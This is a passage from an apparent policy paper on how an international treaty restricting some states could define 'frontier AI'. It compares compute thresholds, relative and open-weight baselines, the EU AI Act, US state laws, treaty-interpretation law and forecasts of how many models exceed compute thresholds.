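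*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) uses a relative definition to study training costs. Of 276 models published between October 2015 and the end of 2023, it includes the 41 that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they came out. It also tests whether three other ways of choosing frontier models would have changed the results.

Most of the rules for selecting models gave similar estimates of the growth in cost. The exception, a rule that picked models by their distance from the long-run trend in compute, left out many of the earlier models and made costs appear to rise more slowly. Cottier and colleagues preferred the top ten because they needed good data only on the leading models. Percentile and trend rules also depend on which smaller models happen to have been recorded.

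The choice of which models to count would matter much more in a treaty than in a study of costs. A trend line barely moves when a few models enter or leave the sample, but a state bound by a treaty cares whether its own model is covered. If a treaty banned the top 20% of registered models and the register held 100, the ban would cover 20. If companies then registered another 100 small models, it would cover 40, and 20 models would become illegal without any change in what they could do.

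Counting the top ten avoids this problem but has others. Cottier and colleagues found similar cost growth whether they counted the top three, five, ten or twenty models, so their study gives negotiators no reason to prefer one of those numbers, although a ban on the top three would restrict a state far less than a ban on the top twenty. They also excluded fine-tuned versions of models already on their list, to avoid counting the same costs twice. Without a similar exclusion, a company that released four variants of one large model would push four rival models off the list, and restrained states could then legally copy those models. A top-ten list also always covers ten models, whether two models are dangerous or forty.

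#### Matching the most advanced models

Governments and companies have mostly defined frontier AI by comparing models' abilities. The Bletchley Declaration compares general-purpose models with "today's most advanced models". It also covers "relevant specific narrow AI" that could cause harm, presumably including systems that only design molecules.

Sixteen companies, among them OpenAI, Google, Samsung and China's Zhipu, changed the wording six months later. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an archive of AI policy documents, frontier models or systems "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The companies dropped "today's", which removed the main reason to read the definition as fixed at the date of signature. They also dropped narrow AI and added "systems", which brings in the software around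 a model as well as the model itself. The EU's AI Act has similar relative wording alongside its compute figure. As a prohibition, the Seoul wording would become:

> *Illustration, matching:* Each restrained State undertakes not to develop or otherwise acquire any general-purpose AI model or system that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models.

Read strictly, an agreement that covers only models matching the best one would forbid very little. Only a handful of models do, so a state bound by the agreement could build a system a few weeks behind the leader without breaking the rules. The wording also leaves unclear whether a model counts as frontier if it is better than the leader at mathematics but worse at programming.

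A time lag fixes the first problem, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* uses a lag of one year. Under the Frontier Model Forum's twelve-month version, models can be compared on either general benchmarks or tests of high-risk abilities, so a model with ordinary overall scores might still qualify if it was unusually good at virology, for example. Testing high-risk abilities is probably more useful for a safety agreement, but the parties would have to agree on which abilities to include.

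#### Better than anyone can download

The last form takes its standard from open-weight models:

> *Illustration, open models:* Each restrained State undertakes not to develop any AI model that outperforms the best open-weight model on the agreed tests.

Under this rule, a state never has to give up something that its own citizens can download. The threshold should also keep rising as open-source models improve. *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a British government paper from the time of the Bletchley summit, predicted that these models would "almost certainly improve behind the Frontier", and so far they have.

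The rule gives a lot of power to whoever publishes weights. If one company in the leading state released a very strong model, the limit would rise for everybody, and nobody could reverse it. The rule also covers only a narrow range of capabilities, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. And it might stop some of the releases that raise the limit. DeepSeek and Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, are Chinese companies. If China were a restrained state, neither could build a model better than the best open one, so neither could publish one. The limit would then depend on a few companies in exempt states, which may see no reason to publish their best models.

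#### One model under each rule

Whether a model is legal can depend on which definition an agreement uses. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out in December 2025, when the largest known training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Rule for restrained states | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No more than a tenth of the largest run | Allowed | It used less than half of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Outside the top ten by training compute | Allowed | More than 30 models had used over 10²⁵ FLOP |
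| Below the most advanced models | Probably allowed | Open-weight models trailed the leaders by some months |
| Below the best model of twelve months earlier | Probably forbidden | They trailed by much less than a year |
| No better than the best open-weight model | Forbidden to build first, allowed to copy | Once published, it was itself an open-weight model |

The last row assumes that no earlier open-weight model was as good. The two compute-based rules exempt DeepSeek-V3.2 because its developers were efficient, which is a poor reason to consider it harmless.

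### Who is the leader?

All of these rules except the one based on open-weight models require somebody to know what the leading developers have built. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, that came from a model it had not released. Outsiders could read the manuscripts but could not test the model. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* lists solving that problem among the advances of frontier AI. A model that no public index could rank was therefore already influencing what people meant by the frontier.

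A treaty could ignore unreleased models, as the Frontier Model Forum does by comparing new models only with those in wide use. Restrained states would then know exactly which models they had to stay behind, but not how far they were behind the most capable model, which might be unreleased.

Alternatively, the leader could report its unreleased models to inspectors. This would reverse the arrangement in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires only states without nuclear weapons to accept international checks. Under a relative definition, inspectors need to see the exempt leader's work to know what everyone else may do. A leader that wanted to advance in private might find this harder to accept than a fixed limit on other states.

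Public rankings of released models do not always agree either. In September 2026, Epoch AI's index ranked GPT-6 Astra first with 167 points. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, moved to a new version of its own index on 7 September. *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* lists Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 as tied at 53 points. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led that index with 58. The two indices combine different tests and use different scales, so a treaty would have to name one of them or create its own.

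Disagreement between indexes matters more under some rules than others. It is harmless if the parties only need to know which state leads, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both American. If they need to know whether a particular model "matches" the best one, the answer can depend on the index, because a model that draws level on one may trail on another. A twelve-month lag reduces the problem. The parties compare a new model with last year's best, which testers have had a year to examine, and they could agree on that model's score before anyone had to comply with a rule based on it.

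### When a treaty leaves the term undefined

Drafters who find a definition too difficult could leave "frontier AI" undefined, as governments have already done in a political text. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), issued by ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union, uses the term throughout without defining it. It refers at one point to "current and frontier AI models", as if frontier models were beyond the current ones. The statement creates no legal obligations, so the gap did little harm. The leaders' declaration from the same summit at least refers to the companies' commitments, which define the term.

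In a binding treaty, the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would govern the question. Article 31 requires the parties to interpret a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The Convention does not specify whether "ordinary meaning" is the meaning at signature or at the time of the dispute.

The leading case on this point concerns an 1858 treaty that set the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua along the San Juan River. The treaty gave Nicaragua sovereignty over the water and Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate it for purposes of "comercio", or commerce. A century and a half later, Costa Rican operators were taking tourists down the river. Nicaragua argued that commerce had meant trade in goods in 1858, when nobody was carrying tourists there.

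The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in *Navigational and Related Rights (Judgment)* (2009). It reasoned that when parties use a generic term they know is likely to change in meaning, in a treaty of very long or unlimited duration, a court must presume that they meant it to change. "Commerce" is a generic term for a class of activity and the 1858 treaty has no end date, so the present meaning applied and Costa Rica could carry paying tourists. According to *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011), a published note on the judgment, lawyers had mostly associated this way of reading treaties with human rights law.

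The presumption has limits, and the International Court of Justice also listed cases in which it had kept the original meaning. In 1952 it gave "dispute" in an 1836 treaty about Morocco the meaning it had when the parties signed, and in 1999 it did the same for "centre of the main channel" in an Anglo-German agreement of 1890. A river channel is a specific feature, and two states that fix a border on it would not expect the phrase to change its meaning.

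"Frontier AI" looks much more like "commerce". It is a generic term, and no party to a treaty about it could claim not to have expected the frontier to move. It is less certain that the treaty would last long enough to qualify. Finke recommends that an agreement run for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set conditions for loosening it. If the period were only a few years, a state could argue that the parties did not expect the treaty to last long and meant the frontier as it stood when they signed.

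A court could also reach a moving definition more simply, by deciding that the ordinary meaning of "frontier AI" is "the most advanced AI". Unlike "commerce", which had to change its meaning before it could cover tourism, that phrase means the same thing every year but refers to different models, much as "the tallest building in the world" refers to different buildings over time. The court would therefore not need any presumption about changing terms.

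A state that wanted a fixed reading would probably rely on the treaty's purpose. If the preamble spoke of preventing mass-casualty weapons, the state could argue that a model able to help make one stays within the treaty's scope even after a better model appears. If the preamble spoke of strategic stability between rivals, the argument for a relative reading would be much stronger. If drafters leave the term undefined, its meaning will therefore depend largely on the preamble.

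A state restrained by the agreement might also argue that courts should read limits on its sovereignty narrowly. Nicaragua made this argument too, but the judges rejected it, holding that a limit on sovereign powers should be interpreted in the same way as any other provision, according to what the parties intended. A party could instead claim that "frontier AI" had a special technical meaning, such as the Seoul wording. *Interpretation Applying the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* explains that, under Article 31(4), it would have to establish that the parties had intended that meaning.

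The parties' conduct after signing also counts as evidence. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, summarised the rules in conclusions attached to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019). If the parties' conduct shows that they agree on a reading, interpreters must take that agreement into account, and it can help to show whether the parties wanted a term to evolve. Companies' conduct may help interpreters assess what the states have done, but it does not count as practice of this kind, so OpenAI and Google could change their definition of frontier AI without changing any state's obligations.

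A regular conference of the parties could supply the missing definition, for example by agreeing each year on a list of frontier models. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, such a decision carries weight as an interpretation only if it expresses agreement in substance among the parties, which adopting it by consensus does not prove. The conclusions also presume that the parties are interpreting their treaty, not amending it, so a conference could not easily use an undefined term to create a new obligation. Silence can count as acceptance when the circumstances call for a reaction, so a state restricted by the treaty that disagreed with the list would have to keep objecting to preserve its own reading.

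## Definitions that join a fixed figure to a moving standard

With a fixed figure, a developer knows in advance whether a rule applies, but the figure becomes outdated. A comparison with the leading models stays current, but a developer cannot always predict the result. Supporters of a mixed definition want to use the figure routinely and the comparison to correct it when it covers the wrong models. Legislators have tried several versions of this since 2023, but all of them regulate companies, so they are only a partial guide to what states would accept.

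### The EU AI Act, article by article

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Companies may still build and sell such models, but complying takes money and effort.

The category rests on a relative definition. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of its official online guide to the Act, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The wording is close to the Seoul definition and contains no number. The Act does not define "recorded", which might exclude models that a company keeps to itself, since outsiders have no record of what they can do.

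According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP therefore starts in the category before anyone has tested it, and its developer does not have to compare it with every leading rival to know which duties apply. A model below the figure can still be in the category if tests show that it matches the leading models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

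Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Since developers plan their compute in advance, the deadline can fall before training ends. With the notification, the company may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The company has the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments that lack enough support.

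Article 52 does not specify what makes a good argument. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company can show that its model does not match the most advanced ones, or that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary, says that safety measures alone do not rebut the presumption and observes that the guidelines leave "most advanced models" broad. A company that compares its model with the most advanced ones therefore does not know how many models that group includes.

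If the Commission accepts the company's arguments, the duties end when it informs the company. If it rejects them, the duties date back to the moment the model crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company that waits for an answer before complying risks having breached them.

The Act explicitly lets a company ask for a reassessment if the Commission itself designated its model. The company can ask six months after the decision if it has "objective, detailed and new reasons", and again six months after a refusal. It could presumably argue that its model is no longer at the frontier. Article 52 does not give the same right to companies whose models entered the category through the compute presumption. They make their case with the notification, and the article sets no date for a second attempt. An old model could therefore stay in the category because of its training compute long after better models had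 overtaken it, unless the Commission raised the compute figure.

#### Which way should the figure move?

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". It gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that might require a change. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, so it does not have to rely on compute alone.

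The instruction supports two opposite changes. If the aim is to catch every model above a fixed level of ability, the updated figure is *T*₀ ÷ *A*, where *T*₀ is the original figure and *A* is the gain in algorithmic efficiency since lawmakers set it. The Act came into force in August 2024. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, *A* had reached 8 by August 2026, and the figure should have fallen to about 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

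If the aim is to catch models that match today's leaders, the figure has to follow the compute of the leading training runs, the largest of which had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2025. The figures from the two readings differ by a factor of about eighty. The phrase "state of the art" and the relative definition in Article 3 favour the higher figure, but a regulator concerned mainly with the harm a model can do to the public would have a good argument for the lower one.

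The Commission had apparently made neither change by late 2026. In November, the version of the Act on its website, which includes the July 2026 amendments, still showed 10²⁵ FLOP. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note from February that listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to the criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but that it had not committed to doing so.

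### American laws at 10²⁶ FLOP

American lawmakers have mostly kept the number and dropped the comparison. Michelle Lopes Maldonado compares the main texts in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), a commentary for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large general model that others can adapt) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its strictest rules apply only to "large" developers, with revenue of $500 million or more. The law also requires an annual reassessment, which is weaker than the Commission's duty to amend because the number can stay in place even if it is found to be out of date.

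New York's RAISE Act began with a similar compute figure but covered only models whose training compute cost at least $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models that a developer trains on the output of a larger one. In March 2026 New York's legislators removed both provisions and adopted California's language. Illinois's SB 315 and the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives, use the same definition. According to Sexton, the California and New York laws lack the EU's explicit power to designate a model below the figure because of what it can do.

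California had earlier considered a mixed definition in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, traces how the definition changed across the bill's drafts. The May 2024 draft covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as well as any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The second test is absolute, but it would have covered more training runs as methods improved.

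After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with a cost test, so that a model had to exceed 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The Institute for Law and AI points out that this reversed the purpose of the second test. The performance test, joined by "or", had brought in capable models that used little compute, whereas the cost test, joined by "and", excluded models that used a lot of compute but had become cheap to train.

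| Text | Figure (operations) | Second test | Effect of the second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, May 2024 draft | 10²⁶ | *or* performs like a 10²⁶ model of 2024 | Adds efficient models |
| SB 1047, final version | 10²⁶, then a figure set by a state agency from 2027 | *and* costs over $100 million | Removes cheap models |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Developer's revenue of $500 million, for the strictest rules | Spares smaller companies |
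| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Matches the most advanced models | Can add or remove models |

#### One model under two laws

Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue launches a new model in Europe and California in late 2026. The company trained it with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as the estimate for GPT-4, and the model is about as capable as GPT-4.

In the EU, the model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. The company notifies the Commission within two weeks and argues that the model does not match the most advanced ones. It has good evidence, since GPT-4 is about forty points behind the leaders of September 2026 on Epoch AI's index. The Commission would probably accept this argument, and the extra duties would end when it informed the company. In California, the model has about a fifth of the compute needed to count as a frontier model, so the company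 files nothing, whatever its revenue.

If the model used the same compute but matched the best in the world, the company would lose its argument in Europe and take on the full set of duties. Its duties in California would not change.

The results partly reverse for an inefficiently trained model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach GPT-4's level. California would treat it as a frontier model and, because of the company's revenue, apply its strictest rules. The company could still ask the Commission to release it from the strictest European rules. Because the European text takes ability into account, it leads to disputes over evidence and is slower to apply than California's, which ignores ability.

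### Flexibility and fair notice

Maldonado thinks legislators should move away from fixed numbers. She sees no strong technical basis for 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order, and expects a threshold meant for a handful of models to cover a couple of hundred by 2030. Each harmless model above the threshold is subject to what she calls a "compliance tax" of audits and reports.

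Besides distillation, she lists techniques that shrink a model after training, such as pruning, which removes parameters the model can do without. These techniques can pass on much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the computation, so the smaller models can fall outside the definition. The computation that reasoning models do after training isn't counted either, so two models with the same abilities can fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

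She wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests models, to write a "dynamic" definition. The Center would base it on capabilities relevant to the risks in question, consult companies and update it regularly. Sexton also wants a capability-based definition at the federal level.

Her proposal is meant to cover the models that present exceptional risks while keeping the category small, and these aims may conflict. If thirty models could help somebody make a biological weapon, a definition based on risk would cover all thirty, but keeping the category small would mean excluding some of them. The Center would need to know which aim takes priority, which the word "dynamic" does not specify.

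The main argument for a fixed number is certainty. The Institute for Law and AI explains that if companies cannot tell whether a law covers them, some will spend money on rules that do not apply to them and others will break rules without meaning to. The public is also worse off, because compliance is weaker and there are more lawsuits over scope. Lawyers often describe the underlying principle as fair notice, meaning that people should be able to find out what the law requires of them before it punishes them. Unlike capability tests, a training compute threshold gives companies this notice before a run begins.

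The Institute does not treat certainty as decisive, though. It calls compute a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions with several layers of proxies tend to drift from their purpose. Its preferred example of an outdated threshold is the American export control on supercomputers. In the 1990s, officials defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration had to revise it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

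An agency can revise a number faster than a legislature can, but not always fast enough to keep up with AI. A US rule change normally takes several months to several years, although officials can skip steps for good cause. The Commerce Department did so in October 2023, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China and waived the usual 30-day wait.

Vague terms also cause legal trouble. In 2010 the US Department of Energy defined "small electric motor" to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to count as small. The department won in 2011 because courts then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court has since ended that practice, and the Institute thinks such a rule would now be less likely to survive. A regulator who had to decide which models are "frontier" would face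 the same kind of lawsuit, with far more money at stake.

The Institute also considers a definition based on familiarity. American chemicals law takes this approach, requiring manufacturers to get permission to make any substance not on the Environmental Protection Agency's list of known ones. An equivalent rule for AI would treat a model as frontier until regulators understood it well enough to put it on a list. The category would change without anyone revising a number. Someone would still have to decide when a model was familiar enough, which the Institute expects to be hard in practice.

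### From a legislature to a treaty

The European Commission can change a company's obligations without the company's consent, though the European Parliament and the member states can block the change. A treaty, by contrast, binds only states that have agreed to it, and under the Vienna Convention an amendment does not normally bind a party that rejects it. States can agree in advance to let a majority or an inspectorate revise the treaty's figure, but they would then be accepting a limit without knowing what it will be in five years, which a government may find hard to defend at home.

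The parties would also want different revisions. An exempt leader worried about better algorithms would want to lower the figure, while a restrained state falling further behind would want to raise it. If both have a veto, the figure will change only when their interests coincide, and the mixed definition will work like an absolute one. The European experience suggests that this can happen even without a veto, since the 10²⁵ figure has lasted more than two years under a single body with a legal duty to keep it current.

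Drafters could avoid repeated votes by writing the revisions into the treaty:

> *Illustration, schedule:* Each restrained State undertakes not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This limit halves every eight months unless all Parties agree otherwise.

States would consent once and could calculate the limit for any future date. After four years it would be about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. A state that wanted to stop the decline would have to persuade every other party, whereas under an ordinary amendment rule it could refuse to vote for a cut. States restrained by the limit would therefore fight hard over the default schedule, and might insist on one that rises with the largest training run. Either formula would be a forecast, and if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the falling schedule would soon forbid harmless models.

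The supercomputer controls show that drafters should also allow for replacing the measure itself. The final version of SB 1047 let a state agency change the compute figures but not switch to another kind of test. A treaty written that way would be of little use if a new method produced dangerous models with very little training compute.

#### Rebuttal and designation

The European right of rebuttal works because the Act regulates models that companies may lawfully build. A restrained state promises not to train such a model at all. If it trained one with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and then proved that the result was harmless, it would already have broken its promise. It would have to argue its case before training, based on the data and the model's purpose, because there would be no model to test. This would work much better for a weather-prediction or drug-design model than for a general-purpose model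 that its developer expected to be mediocre.

Designation raises the opposite problem. An inspectorate could decide that a model below the figure was dangerous, and the state that owned it would be in breach although it had never exceeded the figure. Fair notice matters at least as much for states as for companies, because a breach could lead to sanctions. The treaty could give the state time to shut the model down before any breach began, but this would not help if the developer had already published the weights.

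Somebody also has to judge these arguments. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. No court has jurisdiction over a treaty dispute unless the states accept it, so the drafters would have to name one or create a panel. If the exempt leaders ran the panel, restrained states would have little reason to trust its findings about their models.

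#### Tests that do not transfer

Revenue and cost tests are reasonable for protecting small companies from paperwork, but in a treaty they would create loopholes. A government that wanted to exceed the limit could have a new company with no revenue train the model, and a cost threshold would exempt larger and larger training runs as computing got cheaper.

Models derived from other models need their own rule. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would be 10²⁵ FLOP. As a treaty rule, this would let a restrained state improve an open-weight model a great deal without being treated as having trained a new one. Distillation would take even less compute, because a state could train a small model on the answers of an exempt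 leader's large one. The first version of New York's RAISE Act tried to cover distilled models, and the case for keeping such a provision would be stronger in a treaty.

### What Washington and Beijing have settled

Chinese experts also have doubts about a single threshold. In September 2026 Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, questioned whether one could last. A mixed definition would answer his objection only if the United States and China could agree on revisions, and they have barely begun to talk about limits.

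After their September summit, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. The two sides also used different names for the subject. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes an American text about "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and a Chinese text about "AI". The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but in a treaty one side could claim that the limits covered all advanced AI and the other that they covered only superintelligence in the MIRI team's sense.

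The American agenda for November did not include a threshold. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen around the APEC summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such commitment in the written statements. It is unclear whether the dialogue held its own November round, and neither government appears to have announced a compute or capability threshold.

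Shared testing methods would still help anyone drafting a mixed definition. The European model depends on evidence of whether a system matches the most advanced ones, and the United States and China have no agreed way of producing it.

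## How fast the frontier rises and what each definition then covers

The United States and China have not agreed on a threshold, but researchers have forecast how many models would exceed a given amount of training compute over the next few years. They had domestic laws such as the EU's AI Act in mind, and the same arithmetic applies to a treaty.

### Counting the models above a line

Kumar and Manning published one of the two detailed forecasts in April 2025, using Epoch AI's database of notable models. The database includes models with more than 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million, more than a million monthly users, a record score on a recognised test, or clear historical importance. About 450 of the models had an estimate of training compute. They fitted their forecast to the 296 of these from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024 because records of smaller models tend to be added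 late.

Kumar and Manning forecast the total computing power that AI would use and then divided it among models of different sizes, rather than simply extending the past count. They estimated from past training runs that the total grows 6.3-fold a year, while the researcher Romeo Dean separately forecast 3.4-fold. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight, for a combined rate of about 4.1-fold. They assumed that 40% of this computing power would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to running models and to experiments.

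Kumar and Manning used a regularity in the data to divide the training share among models of different sizes. If a model's training compute is a fraction *m* of that year's largest run, models of that size or smaller account for roughly *mᵏ* of all training compute, with *k* between 0.9 and 1.1. If *k* is 1, models up to a tenth of the largest run's size get a tenth of the compute, and larger models get the other 90%. The program then drew models at random from each size band until it used up the band's compute, and counted how many exceeded each threshold. They ran it 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs.

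The most awkward input is the largest run's share of the year's training compute, which is assumed to be anywhere from 5% to 50%. If the largest run uses 50% of the total, about five average-sized models fit into each tenfold size band, compared with about 56 if it uses 5%.

| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run |
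|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The figures are medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The gap between 165 and 15 overstates the difference in new models, because the first two columns are running totals and the last counts only one year's new models. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives roughly 48 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP in 2028 and 34 above 10²⁶, against 15 near the largest run. An inspectorate with a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore have about three times as many new models to examine that year as one that covered only models near the largest run, along with all the older models above the threshold.

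The yearly count of new models also varies widely around its steady median. In the historical data, the number within a factor of ten of the largest run was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. A relative threshold would probably keep the workload from growing but not make it predictable.

Kumar and Manning checked the method by using it to "forecast" 2020 to 2023 and comparing the results with the real counts. Every real count fell inside the 90% interval, for both fixed and moving thresholds. For models above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2023, the median forecast and the real count were both four. This was a fairly easy test, though, because they had chosen the range for *k* and the largest run's share using data that included those four years, and because some of the intervals were very wide. The interval for models above 10²³ FLOP in 2023 ran from 36 to 128, and the real count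 was 54.

The forecast is probably too low for thresholds far below the frontier, because small models rarely meet the database's criteria. When Kumar and Manning tried to correct for this by giving smaller models a larger share of the compute (*k* between 0.5 and 0.7), the median for 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2028 rose from 165 to 359. Giving equal weight to the two growth rates instead raised it from 165 to 195. They also warn that their counts differ from the number of models a law would cover, since companies may modify existing models or keep a model out of a regulated market. An effective treaty would change the count much more, because restrained states would stop training models above the threshold.

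### Epoch AI's projection and count

The other forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), came five weeks later and starts from spending. It estimates how much companies will invest in the largest computing cluster, how much training that will buy, how many notable models will appear each year and how many of them will come close to the largest run in size. Its median is about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP at the start of 2026, 30 at the start of 2027 and 80 at the start of 2028. Kumar and Manning's medians for the same dates are 7, 24 and 47, so the gap between the forecasts widens, although 80 is still just inside their interval.

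Epoch AI's median projection is 235 models by 2030. The total is 61 if investment stalls with the largest cluster at $30 billion, and 528 if it reaches $1 trillion. The count accelerates in every scenario. Epoch AI also tested its method more strictly than Kumar and Manning did, by fitting it to data up to 2022 and predicting the number of new models in 2024. The predictions were off by about 5 models on average across the top four compute levels, and by 8.5 when the data stopped in 2019.

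The same projection gives some reason to doubt that the count under a relative threshold will stay steady. The number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run in 2030 is 11 in the median scenario, but 3 if one or two companies dominate and 56 if spending spreads widely. A relative threshold keeps the count small only if few companies can afford to train near the frontier.

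By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP, broadly in line with Kumar and Manning's median projection of 45 by the end of that year. But Epoch AI considers its compute estimate high-precision for only nine of the 33, and it could not confidently rule out 22 others. Where developers published too little, it often estimated compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Unless a treaty required developers to report their compute, states would be arguing over estimates like these.

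Lower thresholds cover many more models. Epoch AI counted 11 models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and 81 by 2024, and by May 2025 it knew of at least 324. Part of the rise may reflect more thorough searching. The MIRI draft uses 10²³ FLOP as its limit on further training of older models.

Neither forecast counts efficient open-weight models such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, which stay *below* 10²⁵ FLOP.

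### Two growth rates

Growth in training compute is the easier of the two rates to measure. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold). At fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest run grows 125-fold in three years, or 64- to 216-fold at the ends of the interval.

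This growth may slow. Part of it came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach an economic limit of about nine months around 2027. The leading companies' chip holdings have also been growing faster than the world's total stock. Quarterly sales of AI computing power have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI argues that once a few companies own a large share of all the chips, their growth will depend much more on total production. If their growth slows, a relative threshold would rise more slowly too.

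Algorithmic efficiency is much harder to measure. The MIRI team assumed it grows threefold a year. In 2025 Epoch AI found that existing estimates ranged from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. Other estimates reach about 6-fold, and some reach between 16-fold and 60-fold.

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of models to compare. Epoch AI's table of model scores from May 2026 can support very different figures. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out about 2.4 years after GPT-4 and used less than a quarter of its training compute, a 1.8-fold gain in compute efficiency each year. That is a minimum, because gpt-oss-120b also scores 15 points higher. Kimi K2.5 scores slightly above xAI's Grok 4, which came out less than seven months earlier and used an estimated 86 times as much training compute. That comparison implies an implausible annual gain of more than 3,000-fold.

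Epoch AI labels the figure for Grok 4's compute speculative, but even with a correct figure, comparing Grok 4 with Kimi K2.5 would not be a good measure of improvement in methods. Grok 4 may have been inefficient, and Kimi K2.5's developer had the easier job of reproducing a level of ability that others had already shown to be possible. Estimates of improvement that follow whichever model reaches an existing level with the least compute will therefore be higher than estimates that compare typical models from each year.

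Researchers also differ over which compute to count. If they count only pre-training, any gain from later fine-tuning or from letting the model reason for longer looks like better efficiency. A test that suits those techniques will show faster progress than one that doesn't. The high estimates are still relevant to a treaty, because a state trying to get the most from a compute limit would copy the known method that needs the least compute. The fast catch-up rate might therefore describe that state's progress better than the industry average.

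### How closely followers trail

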